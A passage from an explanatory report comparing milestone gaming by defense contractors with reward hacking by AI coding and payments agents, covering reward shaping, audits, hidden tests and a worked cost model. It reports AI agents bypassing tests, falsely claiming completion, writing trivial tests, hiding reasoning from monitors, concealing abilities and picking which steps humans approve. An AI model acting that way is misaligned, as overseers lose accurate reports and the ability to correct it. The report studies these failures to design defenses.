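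This result is more favorable to milestone rewards than the earlier experiments with learned judges, in which the judges' scores kept rising while success fell. This is probably because Hu and colleagues could compare each stage with the right answer. Few real projects allow that, since a buyer who already had the correct billing database would not need an agent to build it. The training tasks were also short, taking a strong agent a median of 12 minutes.

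Rewarding milestones can lead an agent to choose an approach that never finishes the task, even when progress is measured perfectly. Suppose one approach reliably reaches 0.9 progress but can never pass the final check, and another has a 15 percent chance of complete success and otherwise achieves nothing. If progress is weighted at 0.25 and complete success earns 1.25 in total, the first approach earns 0.225 on average and the second about 0.19, so an agent trained on this reward would prefer the first. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals are possible when results are uncertain. A smaller reward for progress makes them rarer but also weakens the signal that helps the agent learn.

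Other training studies show how gaming can develop. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Thaman in which further reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 percent. They also cite *Countdown-Code*, in which training a model on data with just 1 percent cheating examples led it to cheat far more during later reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues describe a model that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from an automated judge but not its accuracy. This is the closest training evidence to a false progress report, although the model was simulating an agent's surroundings, not reporting on its own work as an agent.

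### From hours to weeks

The measured rates of gaming come from runs of hours, not weeks. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) comes closer, describing a system that develops software over several days. On 15 difficult tasks, the system raised GPT-5.5's average score from 0.31 to as much as 0.54, but the scores don't show how the agent achieved them. The agents that wrote the computer-checked proofs worked for longer, but Lean checked every stage, so we can't infer much from their success about projects with weaker milestones.

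A low bypass rate over a few hours can become a high risk over several weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a bypass in 0.5 percent of its *SWE-Marathon* runs. If each run lasted six hours and the risk stayed the same in every later six-hour period, the chance of at least one bypass in four weeks of continuous work would be 1 − 0.995¹¹², or about 43 percent. For a model with a rate of 26 percent, at least one bypass would be almost certain.

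The actual risk of cheating will vary over the project. Most of it may fall in the few days when the agent is stuck, or the agent may find one shortcut early and use it for the rest of the project. The agent may also spend much of the month waiting for approvals and deliveries, with few chances to cheat.

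## Whether audits and better-designed milestones stop the gaming

The case for rewarding intermediate work depends mostly on whether someone can fix a bad measure. If audits catch false progress, or better milestones remove the incentive to fake it, buyers can pay for milestones and developers can train AI agents on them without much risk. Otherwise, they have to stop rewarding milestones or accept the gaming.

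### Reviews of contractors' measuring systems

In 2015 DoD raised the contract value at which it must review a contractor's earned value system from $50 million to $100 million. Contracts between the two figures lost their reviews, so researchers could study whether the reviews had helped. *Effect of the Earned Value Management System (EVMS) Compliance Review Threshold Increase* (Monohan and Loveday, 2020), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, compared four weapons programs, all in development under cost-plus contracts.

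| Program | Contract value | Government reviews | Period of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50–100 million | Stopped in 2015 | Six years around the change |
| B | Under $50 million | Never required | Four years around the change |
| C | Over $100 million | Throughout | About four years around the change |
| D | Over $100 million | Throughout | Six years before the change |

For each program, they tracked the cost and schedule indices and the share of work elements with at least one "tripwire". A tripwire is an anomaly in the data, such as credit for work with no recorded cost, or spending that already exceeds the forecast final cost.

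Program A's share of anomalies stayed steady after the reviews stopped. Its CPI kept falling, as it had since the program began. Program C had continuous reviews, yet at times nearly 40 percent of its work elements contained an anomaly. On program D, anomalies generally increased despite the reviews. Monohan and Loveday concluded that the reviews had no discernible effect on the data or the contractors' performance.

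The study had almost no power to detect an effect, because only program A lost its reviews. Monohan and Loveday found two affected programs at the same stage of development, and only one of those had continuous data. They read the trends from charts and did not test for significance. Even if reviews made no difference, any one program would have a roughly even chance of getting worse after 2015. Five programs would all have to get worse, which has a probability of about 1 in 32, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

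The comparison with program B is also weaker than it looks, because programs A and B had the same prime contractor. A review covers a contractor's system, not a single program, so program B may have benefited from reviews the government carried out because of program A.

Tripwires also detect inconsistent records more readily than false progress. When a buyer gives half credit for an empty design document, the entries for cost, credit and schedule can still all agree. The thesis gives no reason to believe that reviews prevent this kind of gaming, but it is only very weak evidence that they don't.

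### How thorough were the reviews?

Ending a review may change little if the review was superficial. The DoD Inspector General's *Report on Allegation of Unsatisfactory Conditions* (2010) examines two 2008 reviews of a contractor in Tucson, Arizona, both led by a specialist center within the Defense Contract Management Agency. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, DoD's financial auditor, was supposed to check the accounting.

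The center allowed two weeks, its standard period for major contractors across the country, to test the contractor against all 32 guidelines. It gave the contractor the results on the last day, before the auditors had finished. Their report came six weeks later and added failures on two guidelines. One involved "remapping", in which the contractor realigned its recorded costs to match the budgeted amounts in its performance reports. Moving a cost from one part of a project to another can make a troubled part look efficient without changing the total.

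The center dismissed both findings as isolated, without discussing them with the auditors. The DoD Inspector General disagreed, because the auditors had found failures on two of the five programs they examined.

In August the center returned to check whether the contractor had fixed the original problems. It allowed four days for the review and told the contractor in advance which programs, reports and period it would examine. The auditors declined to take part on those terms, so the center used a former auditor from its own staff and found the corrections adequate. Announcing the sample has the same weakness as the visible tests in *SpecBench*, because the party being checked knows in advance what will be examined.

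The inspector general concluded that the center had not shown independence and had failed to recommend suspending or withdrawing approval of the system when failures continued. The agency accepted seven of the eight recommendations but disputed the finding about how it had conducted the reviews. The case does not prove that the contractor's progress figures were false, but it suggests another reading of the thesis, that reviews like these had little effect and stricter ones might have more.

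At NASA, formal surveillance did not guarantee good data either. GAO's *Earned Value Management Implementation across Major Spaceflight Projects Is Uneven* (2012) assessed ten projects with combined development costs of more than $14 billion. Four had formal surveillance reviews, and the other six had monthly data reviews. Only three projects had reliable data, so at least one of the four with formal surveillance lacked it. GAO found so many unexplained anomalies that it questioned the rigor of both kinds of review.

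NASA staff told GAO that the agency's culture put engineering ahead of cost and schedule data, and that too few people could analyze that data. GAO still recommended formal surveillance for every project. That may be good advice, but ten projects are too few to show that surveillance improves data, and GAO checked whether the data were complete and explained, not whether anyone had gamed them.

All of these reviews dealt mainly with systems and records. Inspecting the work itself may work better. In the 2013 payment audit, for example, an official insisted on seeing a contractor's parts and learned that some were suspect. This one case doesn't show how often inspection succeeds, but a reviewer can recognize an empty drawing much more easily by looking at it than by checking the accounts.

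### The frigate's corrected measure

The Navy eventually stopped giving the Constellation frigate's builder partial credit for submitting design documents. Its new measure counted each document as either approved or not approved. This applies the 0/100 crediting rule to design documents, so submitting an empty file earns no credit.

The reported figure fell from 92 percent to a more realistic 70 percent, despite 16 more months of design work. The new measure also made it possible to forecast when the Navy would finish approving documents, which was impossible with the old figure because it rose whenever a file arrived. The Navy had approved 168 of 511 documents by February 2024. If the 70 percent reported that December means about 358 documents, the Navy was approving 19 a month, and at that rate the remaining 153 would take about eight more months.

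It is harder to tell whether the shipyard stopped sending incomplete documents. Navy officials thought it had sent them to meet the contract's submission deadlines, and a new way of counting does not change those deadlines. An approval rule also puts pressure on the people who approve, and the Navy had accepted doubtful milestones on the A-12.

The correction came too late to test its main benefit, because the Navy had already approved the start of construction.

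### Taking back credit for lost progress

Developers who train agents can change the incentive itself, more precisely than most contracts allow. Suppose the billing agent earns one point each time its migrated records pass a test. It could pass, damage the records, repair them and pass again, earning another point each time, indefinitely. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling a small area to collect the same items and never finished the race.

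Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proposed a remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, known as potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives every state of the work a number, its potential Φ, which expresses how promising that state is. The agent then earns the change in potential at each step:

shaping reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward is worth if it comes one step later. If γ is 1, the rewards over a run of n steps add up as follows:

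[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). The total depends only on the potentials at the start and the end, so a detour that returns to the same state earns nothing.

| Event | Potential afterward | Simple milestone reward | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
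| The records pass the test | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| The agent damages the records | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The records pass again | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | 2 | 1 |

To complete the guarantee, the designer sets the potential to zero when the run ends, which takes back the last point. Every run from the same starting state then has the same shaping total, whatever the agent did, so the final reward alone determines which behavior earns the most.

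This resembles contract financing, which the buyer recovers on delivery or default. In both cases, the early credit helps the work progress without increasing the final total. The comparison is informal and not part of the theory.

The milestone reward in *Tev* prevents some gaming. An agent earns nothing extra by damaging and repairing records, but it keeps its partial credit when a run fails. This is why the agent in the earlier example preferred an approach that made reliable progress but could never finish. If it had to return the partial credit after a failed run, that approach would be worth nothing, while the one with a 15 percent chance of success would be worth 0.15.

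With full repayment, however, a failed run that repaired nine-tenths of the records ends with the same total as one that did nothing. Rewarding progress was supposed to distinguish the two, but an algorithm that compares only the totals of whole runs can't do so. Shaping therefore helps only algorithms that give credit to individual steps.

### What shaping cannot fix

Shaping protects against bad milestones, but not against a bad final check. If the acceptance test for the billing system counts bills without checking the amounts, any method that produces enough bills still earns the most reward, even if the amounts are wrong. The guarantee also covers only the best possible behavior under the reward, so a model with limited training may learn something worse, especially if the potentials point it in the wrong direction.

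If the designer leaves the discount factor γ out of the formula, an agent can gain from a project that fails. Suppose rewards lose 10 percent of their value with each step, and an agent earns one point for a milestone, then returns it two steps later when the project fails. The returned point is worth only 0.81 by then, so the agent keeps a net gain of 0.19.

The correct formula deducts reward while the agent holds a milestone. The agent receives 0.9 for the milestone, loses 0.1 for holding it, then gives back 1. Discounted to the start, these total 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.81 = 0. The problem seldom arises with language models because, as Yang and colleagues note, nearly all language-model training uses a discount factor of 1.

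### When does a step reward preserve the best outcome?

Shaping is one way to reward steps without changing the best behavior. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives the general condition. Maximizing the process reward is certain to produce the best outcome if and only if, in every situation the agent can be in, every action that leads to the highest total process reward from there on also leads to the best final outcome. Only the ranking of actions matters, so the two rewards can differ in size. If a good action and a bad one tie for the highest process reward, the condition fails, because the agent might pick the bad one.

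Suppose the billing agent can spend today either copying records or writing a test of the totals, and the test gives customers a better chance of correct bills. Copying earns 10 points today and 50 later, while the test earns nothing today and 80 later. An agent that gets credit only for today's points will copy records. If the algorithm counts later points at a fraction c of their value, copying is worth 10 + 50c and the test is worth 80c, so the agent will write the test when c exceeds one-third.

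Wu and colleagues tested this in a small game whose best strategy they could calculate exactly. An agent had to guess a hidden answer and could first pay for evidence from various tools. A model trained on final results behaved most like the best strategy, while one trained on immediate progress behaved most like a rule that looks only one purchase ahead. Training on a shaped reward with small disturbances that canceled out over the run also kept the model close to the best strategy.

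They then varied the fraction of credit given for later progress from 0 to 1. The models switched from short-sighted to far-sighted choices at a fraction between 0.5 and 0.7, and the reward stopped violating the condition on the test cases at a fraction between 0.90 and 0.95. The contrast between final and immediate rewards also appeared in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that read descriptions of the tools in ordinary English.

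The condition is more useful for explaining failures than for certifying real milestones. To check it in every situation, a designer would have to know the best action in each one, and would then have little need to train an agent. The experiments also used hand-written scoring rules, so they provide little evidence about judges that are trained models.

Preserving the best outcome can also be undesirable, because a step reward that meets Wu and colleagues' condition preserves any incentive to fool the final check. Such a reward suits a task like a Lean proof, where fooling the check is very hard, better than a billing system with a weak acceptance test. MONA deliberately keeps later results from affecting a step's reward, so that the agent has no reason to corrupt those results.

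### Milestones taken from successful runs

Several recent training methods give up the exact guarantee and try to choose better milestones instead. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, trained agents to operate Android phones. A language model reads a successful run and extracts its key steps, such as pressing the search button. Later runs are scored on their final result and earn extra credit for matching those steps in order. When the agent finds a better route, the milestones change to match it. In a successful run, only the steps that reach a milestone earn the extra credit, while in a failed run every step earns some credit based on the share of milestones reached.

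The table shows the share of AndroidWorld tasks that a model with 7 billion parameters completed.

| Training reward | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 32.8% | 14.3% |
| Process reward | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Outcome reward | 39.7% | 9.5% |
| Adaptive milestones plus outcome | 44.0% | 19.0% |

The hard-task figures are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, of which the milestone method would have solved four and outcome reward two. The overall gain is more convincing. Much of it came from having milestones at all, since fixed milestones written by people reached 41.4 percent. On a second set of phone tasks, the human-written milestones did slightly better than the adaptive ones, at 63.0 percent against 61.1.

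An agent can't earn credit twice for the same milestone, because only the next one in the list counts. But the method compares a text description of the agent's action with the milestone's wording, so it can confirm that the agent pressed the search button but not that the search found anything. Zheng and colleagues measured finished tasks and did not count attempts at gaming. Their results suggest that these milestones did not distract the agent from the task, but they don't show that the milestones can't be gamed.

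*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for milestones by comparing many attempts at the same task. A state becomes a candidate if successful attempts pass through it, and it gains weight if attempts that reach it succeed more often than average. A state that recurs only in failed attempts counts as a "trap", and the agent loses credit for moving toward it. The method then checks whether the step into a milestone brought the agent closer to the goal and whether it worked out better than other steps from the same starting point.

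| Method | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Shopping tasks (WebShop) |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, which scores distance from the goal | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| The same with unweighted milestones added | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Full MileGPO | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Adding milestones without weighing the evidence for them made the agent worse. Many states that successful runs pass through are incidental to the success, like kickoff meetings in a healthy project. The gain on shopping tasks is also uncertain, because the 74.8 percent for GraphGPO comes from Qian and colleagues' own rerun. GraphGPO's developers had reported 78.7 percent, about the same as MileGPO's score.

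Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is not true potential-based shaping. It gives credit for moving toward a milestone but deducts nothing for moving away. On its own, this part of the reward would credit a milestone twice if the agent passed it, broke it and passed it again. The full method worked well on short tasks with a reliable final result, but a capable agent on a longer task would have more opportunity to exploit the missing deduction.

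### Paying for the result only if the steps are sound

A developer can also make the final reward depend on the steps. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, compared several ways of doing this on synthetic arithmetic problems. Their program knew the correct reasoning for every problem, so it could check each step exactly. One version of the reward blends the two checks:

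reward = α × (1 if the answer is right) + (1 − α) × share of steps that are right

A stricter version pays for a right answer only if every step is right. The table gives the reward for three invented ten-step solutions.

| Solution | Answer only | Blend with α = 0.2 | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps right, answer right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eight steps right, answer right | 1 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Eight steps right, answer wrong | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |

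The blend still gives a high reward for a wrong answer, as a milestone contract can pay well for a failed project. The strict version rewards neither sound steps that fail to reach the right answer nor a right answer reached through unsound steps.

On problems harder than those in training, checking the steps raised the success rate on a single attempt by 4 to 5 percent, and the solutions contained fewer structural errors. Zhang and colleagues counted a solution as successful only if both its steps and its answer were right, so the test measured the same thing the new rewards had trained. The models were also tiny, with 100 million parameters. In most real work, nobody has a complete list of correct steps, and a strict rule based on an incomplete list would penalize an agent for finding a better method.

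Penalizing a model for bad reasoning can also teach it to hide that reasoning. Yang and colleagues describe work by Bowen Baker and others in which light pressure on a model's written reasoning could improve performance, but heavy penalties led models to conceal their intentions by writing harmless-looking text. Using audit results in training can therefore make later audits less informative.

### Summing step scores or taking the lowest

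How an algorithm combines step scores also affects gaming. *Stop Summation*, which described the model that learned to reply "Happy Birthday", identifies adding up the scores as a main cause of gaming with process reward models. According to Yang and colleagues, gaming falls substantially if the algorithm instead values a step by the lowest of the scores that follow.

Suppose a judge scores each step of a solution from 0 to 1. A sound solution has four steps that score 0.9 each, for a sum of 3.6. A padded solution adds six harmless remarks that also score 0.9 and one serious error that scores 0.1, so its sum is 9.1, higher than the sound solution's despite the error. If the judge instead uses the lowest step score, the sound solution gets 0.9 and the padded one gets 0.1, which more padding can't raise.

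Overall cost indices have the same weakness as the sum. In the earlier space project, for example, savings on support work partly hid the trouble with the instrument.

Rating a run by its lowest score is only as reliable as the judge, because one mistaken low score can give a good run a bad rating. An agent can also avoid low scores by doing very little.

### Refusing unsupported claims of completion

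Checks of this kind are little use if the software accepts the agent's claim that the job is finished. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with a target number of items, such as finding 50 files in a software project that fit a description. A separate program checked each item the agent submitted and kept a verified count of the distinct, valid ones. If the target is 100 items and an agent claims 100 when the program has accepted 82, the error in the agent's reported count is 18 percent of the target. A false completion is a claim to have finished before the verified count reaches the target.

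Cai and colleagues ran the same tasks under three kinds of control software. The first let the agent stop when it chose. The second kept the run going until the verified count reached the target. The third also kept a record of accepted work, removed duplicates and directed the agent to the remaining work. The table combines results for GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, each in two agent frameworks.

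| Control software | Finding files | Small data and repair jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops when it chooses | 20% | 0% |
| Refuses false completion | 25% | 0% |
| Refuses false completion and tracks verified work | 73% | 35% |

Refusing false claims made the reports trustworthy but barely increased the amount of finished work, just as refusing to pay a contractor's invoice does not teach the contractor how to finish a ship. Agents that could not stop often resubmitted the same items, and the share of duplicates rose in five of the six combinations of model and framework.

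The software that tracked verified work made most of the difference, but it also did part of the job itself by dropping repeated submissions and moving the agent on to search pages it had not yet seen. The system as a whole therefore improved, which does not mean that the agents became more honest or more capable. With GPT-5.4, general-purpose memory systems did about as well at finding files, at 72 percent.

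Better agent products still struggled with larger targets. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 solved many tasks that required 50 files, but only three of nine in each test condition when the target was 100 files. Adding a checklist to the instructions did not help.

The tracking software needs a checker that can verify each item while the work is under way. The billing agent's owner could compare each account with the old database right after it was migrated, but would have to rely on a reviewer's judgment for the design of the new system. Cai and colleagues note that their method does not directly apply when a human can judge progress only at the end.

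## Applying the contractor evidence to a four-week agent project

The frigate's builder received credit for files with no design in them, and coding agents have passed visible tests with software that failed once its features had to work together. The causes could still be different, and a remedy that suits a shipyard might do nothing for an agent. An argument from contractors to agents needs four premises:

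1. The worker produces the evidence of progress.
2. Credit follows that evidence.
3. The overseer cannot cheaply inspect the work itself.
4. The worker keeps early credit even if the product fails.

If all four conditions hold, a company or an AI agent can gain by producing evidence of progress instead of making progress. The table separates an agent in training, whose scores are used to change the model, from a deployed agent, whose scores are only reported to its owner.

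| Premise | Contractor | Agent in training | Deployed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the evidence | Mostly true | Partly true, since the developer usually runs the tests | Often true |
| Credit follows the evidence | True | True, and automatic | Mostly false |
| Inspection is expensive | Often true | False where a program can check the work | True for reading, less so for testing |
| Keeps early credit | True of fees, less so of advance payments | The designer decides | False for the agent, possibly true for its seller |

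### Who produces the evidence, and what it earns

Contractors control much of the evidence about their own work, because their staff often draft the payment schedules and estimate how much of each job is done. An agent in training usually has less control, because the developer's program runs the tests and computes the score. It has more if it writes the tests itself, as in the MONA experiment, where a model learned to write trivial ones. A deployed agent often has the most control, because in many frameworks the model's own completion signal ends the run.

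Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party delegates work to another whose interests and knowledge differ from its own. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) give three reasons why a supervisor cannot easily find out what an AI agent knows. The agent has read material that the supervisor has not, its reasoning is hard to work out from the model's parameters, and its explanations may omit the reasoning that led to a decision.

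Rewards depend more directly on evidence in training than in procurement. A contractor's managers have to notice that a buyer accepts weak evidence and then decide to take advantage of it, whereas a training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely without anyone deciding to exploit weak evidence.

After training, the connection between incentives and an agent's behavior nearly disappears. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested two models on 60 personal-assistant tasks, in 240 runs. Instructions worded as incentives had no detectable effect on verified success (p = 0.62), though an experiment this size could miss a small one. A policy that matched computing resources to the task raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost, but more computing can help an agent whether or not it responds to incentives. Promising a deployed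 agent a bonus for finishing week one is therefore probably pointless, and the agent may still game the week-one check out of a habit it acquired in training.

An owner can partly restore the connection by giving successful agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes teams that review an agent's work closely at first, then expand its autonomy on the kinds of task where it has repeatedly succeeded. The model does not learn from being given more autonomy, but an owner who relies on weak evidence will give it to the wrong agents.

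### How cheaply an overseer can inspect the work

Reading an agent's work is an unreliable way to check it, even when there is little to read. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to produce single Python functions with a coding agent. Some functions had a planted defect that the available checks did not catch, and the researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

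Skill helped, with the seven advanced programmers fixing 57 percent of the defects and the six beginners 17 percent. Time probably helped too, since programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A four-week migration by an agent might contain 3,000 functions. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks.

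Alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 planted defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results are discouraging for anyone who plans to approve an agent's steps for a month.

Inspection is much cheaper where a program can check the substance, as it can for migrated account balances.

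### Keeping credit after a failure

Contractors keep less than they appear to, because the government is entitled to recover milestone financing after a default. However, they generally keep award fees for good interim ratings. For an agent in training, the designer decides whether it keeps the reward for interim milestones if the project later fails.

*LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two choices directly by training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions that required connecting facts scattered through long documents. A response earned 0.7 for a correct answer and up to 0.3 for mentioning the people, places and other items in the correct chain of reasoning. One version of the training gave this partial credit even when the answer was wrong, while the other gave nothing for a wrong answer.

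| Training reward | Average score on five tests |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 53.3 |
| Final answer only | 53.7 |
| Partial credit, kept after a wrong answer | 57.1 |
| Partial credit, lost after a wrong answer | 59.0 |

The model that kept its partial credit collected more total reward during training, because wrong answers now earned some, but it did worse on the tests. Lin and colleagues think the rule encouraged it to list likely names from the documents. It still did better than the model that received no partial credit.

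*OpenReward* (2025) also suggests a middle course between rewarding the process and rewarding only the result. It describes a model that learned to judge long answers with the help of search tools. The model searched too much when it earned credit for using the tools regardless of its final judgment, and its searches were cursory when only the final judgment counted.

A deployed agent receives no credit that it could keep after a project fails, but a company that sells the agent's work might bill for week one and keep the money when the project fails in week four. The company is then a contractor in the ordinary sense.

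### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) develops the comparison in detail. It starts with an ideal that economists call a complete contingent contract, which would specify the worker's reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one for most jobs because people cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and a court cannot verify everything that matters.

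Reward functions have gaps for reasons similar to those in contracts. Designers overlook situations, engineering is expensive, and nobody yet knows how to teach some goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should plan for them. They also adopt Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken, or sometimes drop, rewards for easily measured results.

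Economists also suggest selling the business to the worker, who then bears all the consequences of the work. For an AI system, this would mean a reward based on broader returns. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system for tagging photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the network's size and penalized for bad publicity. A payments agent could similarly learn from failed charges and customer complaints over several months. Such a reward would be harder to game, but it would arrive late and depend on many things besides the agent's work.

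They also argue that an AI system can need an incentive to cooperate, as a contractor with its own interests does, even though a designer chooses the system's goal. Their reason is that the system and the designer have different goals as soon as the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. This is convincing for an agent in training on a flawed reward, but less so for a deployed agent, which may or may not have learned to pursue that reward.

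The paper contains no experiments, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls it "mostly a conceptual framework." The framework can help a developer look for gaps in a reward, but it doesn't estimate how often agents will exploit them.

*Principal and agent*, a blog post from Brief, which sells software that supplies background information to coding agents, disputes part of the comparison with contractors. It argues that agents do not shirk and have no private interests. On this view, the main problem is that the owner knows things the agent does not, such as what a customer's contract promises, so the agent assumes a common default. Brief profits from this diagnosis, but it is plausible. A payments agent could easily mishandle a large customer's special refund terms because nobody mentioned them. The post concedes that agents may still optimize a test instead of the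 goal behind it. By week three, the owner also lacks information, because they have not read most of what the agent did.

*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, that AI is subject to misaligned incentives much as people are. An agent may inherit contradictory goals from different sources, and some agents have hidden their abilities to avoid pursuing a user's goal. Rauba and colleagues agree, and recommend economic remedies such as pay that depends on results. They give the example of a mine owner who cannot watch a worker and so pays a bonus for a large find of gold. The bonus works because the owner can recognize gold, whereas buyers who pay for milestones often cannot tell whether what they are paying for is real.

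The contractor record can also make AI seem less alarming. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that the fear of AI systems gaming every standard until people lose control does not fit what economists know about agents who fail their employers. The procurement cases are consistent with that argument, since they ended in delays, losses and canceled programs. But those contractors faced courts, auditors and competitors, so their record is reassuring about AI only if AI faces similar restraints.

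### Which differences matter

**Cash.** An agent has no need of early money, which weakens the inference from front-loaded contracts and unbalanced bids.

The executives behind the V.C. Summer reactors made optimistic statements when they had investors to reassure. An agent has no investors, so those statements are weaker evidence of how it will report its own progress. They are more relevant to claims made by the company that develops or sells the agent, which may have investors to reassure.

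AI agents' lack of legal liability strengthens the inference that they will game milestones as contractors have, because it removes a restraint. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it, because people understand that the contract includes an unwritten duty not to break things and that others will punish a breach. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Contractors have exploited poor milestones despite such duties, so an agent that has not learned them may go further.

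Complete logs weaken the inference only somewhat. The runtime in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world, so that an interrupted agent can resume. The record can show that the agent issued a refund, but not that the customer was owed one. Logs are also hard to interpret. Desai and colleagues found that several attempted exploits took 30 to 40 steps or more, and each step might look harmless on its own.

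Agent runs can be repeated, which considerably weakens the inference from contractors to agents. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) reports replaying 1,901 continuations from 190 points partway through agent runs in 12.7 hours. The Navy could not build the same frigate twice from the halfway point to find out which decision had caused the delay. But the agents in the paper only had to find the relevant files in a software project. A payments agent that has charged real cards cannot go back, so its owner can repeat only the parts that run on test data.

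Held-out tests do the most to weaken the inference from contractors to agents. A milestone contract has to define success, so a contractor usually knows what the buyer will check. *Compiled Agency* (2026) describes a procedure for agents that write programs to play games. Researchers freeze intermediate versions and later run them on cases that were unavailable to the agent during development, which lets them measure progress at each stage.

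The amount of code agents produce strengthens the inference from contractors to agents. Once agents write more code than developers can review, tests are often the only oversight. In *SpecBench*, the largest gap between scores on visible and hidden tests was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

Training can build one trick into every copy of a model, whereas a shipyard that discovers a weak milestone does not automatically teach it to other shipyards. This difference also strengthens the inference from contractors to agents. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) examines how agents may also pass tricks to each other. But a developer who finds a trick can train it out of every copy at once. Cheating on one software benchmark fell sharply between two successive Anthropic models, while Pentagon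 auditors found poor payment milestones in two audits ten years apart.

The procurement record is therefore a better guide to what kinds of gaming to expect than to how often gaming will happen. It applies most closely to an agent being trained on checks that are easy to satisfy, and least to a deployed agent that faces good hidden tests.

### A four-week payments migration

Suppose a company wants an agent to move its payments system to new software in four weeks. The system charges cards, renews subscriptions, issues refunds and pays sellers. A developer has trained four versions of the agent on practice migrations, using a different supervision scheme for each version, and the company supervises each version under the scheme it was trained with.

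- **Approval of steps:** a senior engineer judges each step before seeing its results, and later results do not affect its credit.
- **Milestone reward:** the agent earns credit for passing a weekly check, such as moving 250,000 accounts.
- **Outcome-only reward:** the agent earns credit only for passing a final acceptance test, which it can read.
- **Unrewarded checkpoints:** the company runs weekly checks that earn nothing, and credit depends on a final test that the agent never sees.

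| Scheme | Likeliest gaming | When it would probably come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of steps | Careful-looking plans and code that put off hard cases, such as partial refunds | Week three or four, when the hard cases remain, or after launch |
| Milestone reward | Moving simple accounts first, or copying records that pass the count but contain wrong fees | The final test, or the first monthly accounts |
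| Outcome-only reward | Special handling for the transactions in the acceptance test | After launch, when an unusual transaction arrives |
| Unrewarded checkpoints | Neglecting rare payments that a hidden test seems unlikely to include | A weekly check, the final test, or months later if no test covers them |

An agent could also choose which steps to submit for approval. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a system might ask for human input where it already agrees with its overseer and act alone where they disagree. The engineer, rather than the agent, should therefore decide which steps need approval.

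To compare costs, suppose a flaw found at the end of week one costs $50,000, because the agent has to repeat a week. A flaw found by the final test costs $200,000 for four lost weeks, and one found after launch costs $1 million in wrong charges and repairs. Let p be the chance of a serious flaw, e the chance that an early check finds it, and f the chance that the final test finds it if the early check did not. In thousands of dollars:

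expected cost = supervision + p × [50e + 200(1 − e)f + 1,000(1 − e)(1 − f)]

The probabilities below are illustrative. Only the 40 percent for an engineer's early review is close to a measured result, in which programmers fixed 39 percent of planted defects. Supervision here means the cost beyond that of an ordinary acceptance test.

| Scheme | p: honest + gamed flaws | e | f | Supervision | Flaw reaches customers | Expected cost |
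|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of steps | 20% + 5% | 40% | 50% | $80,000 | 7.5% | $175,000 |
| Milestone reward | 20% + 15% | 20% | 50% | $20,000 | 14% | $192,000 |
| Outcome-only reward | 25% + 10% | 0% | 50% | $0 | 17.5% | $210,000 |
| Unrewarded checkpoints | 25% + 5% | 60% | 80% | $50,000 | 2.4% | $102,000 |

In these figures, an agent trained with milestone reward produces fewer honest flaws than one trained with outcome-only reward, because it gets more guidance in training. But weekly checks find only 20 percent of its flaws, compared with 60 percent when checkpoints are unrewarded, because the agent has learned to pass checks of that kind.

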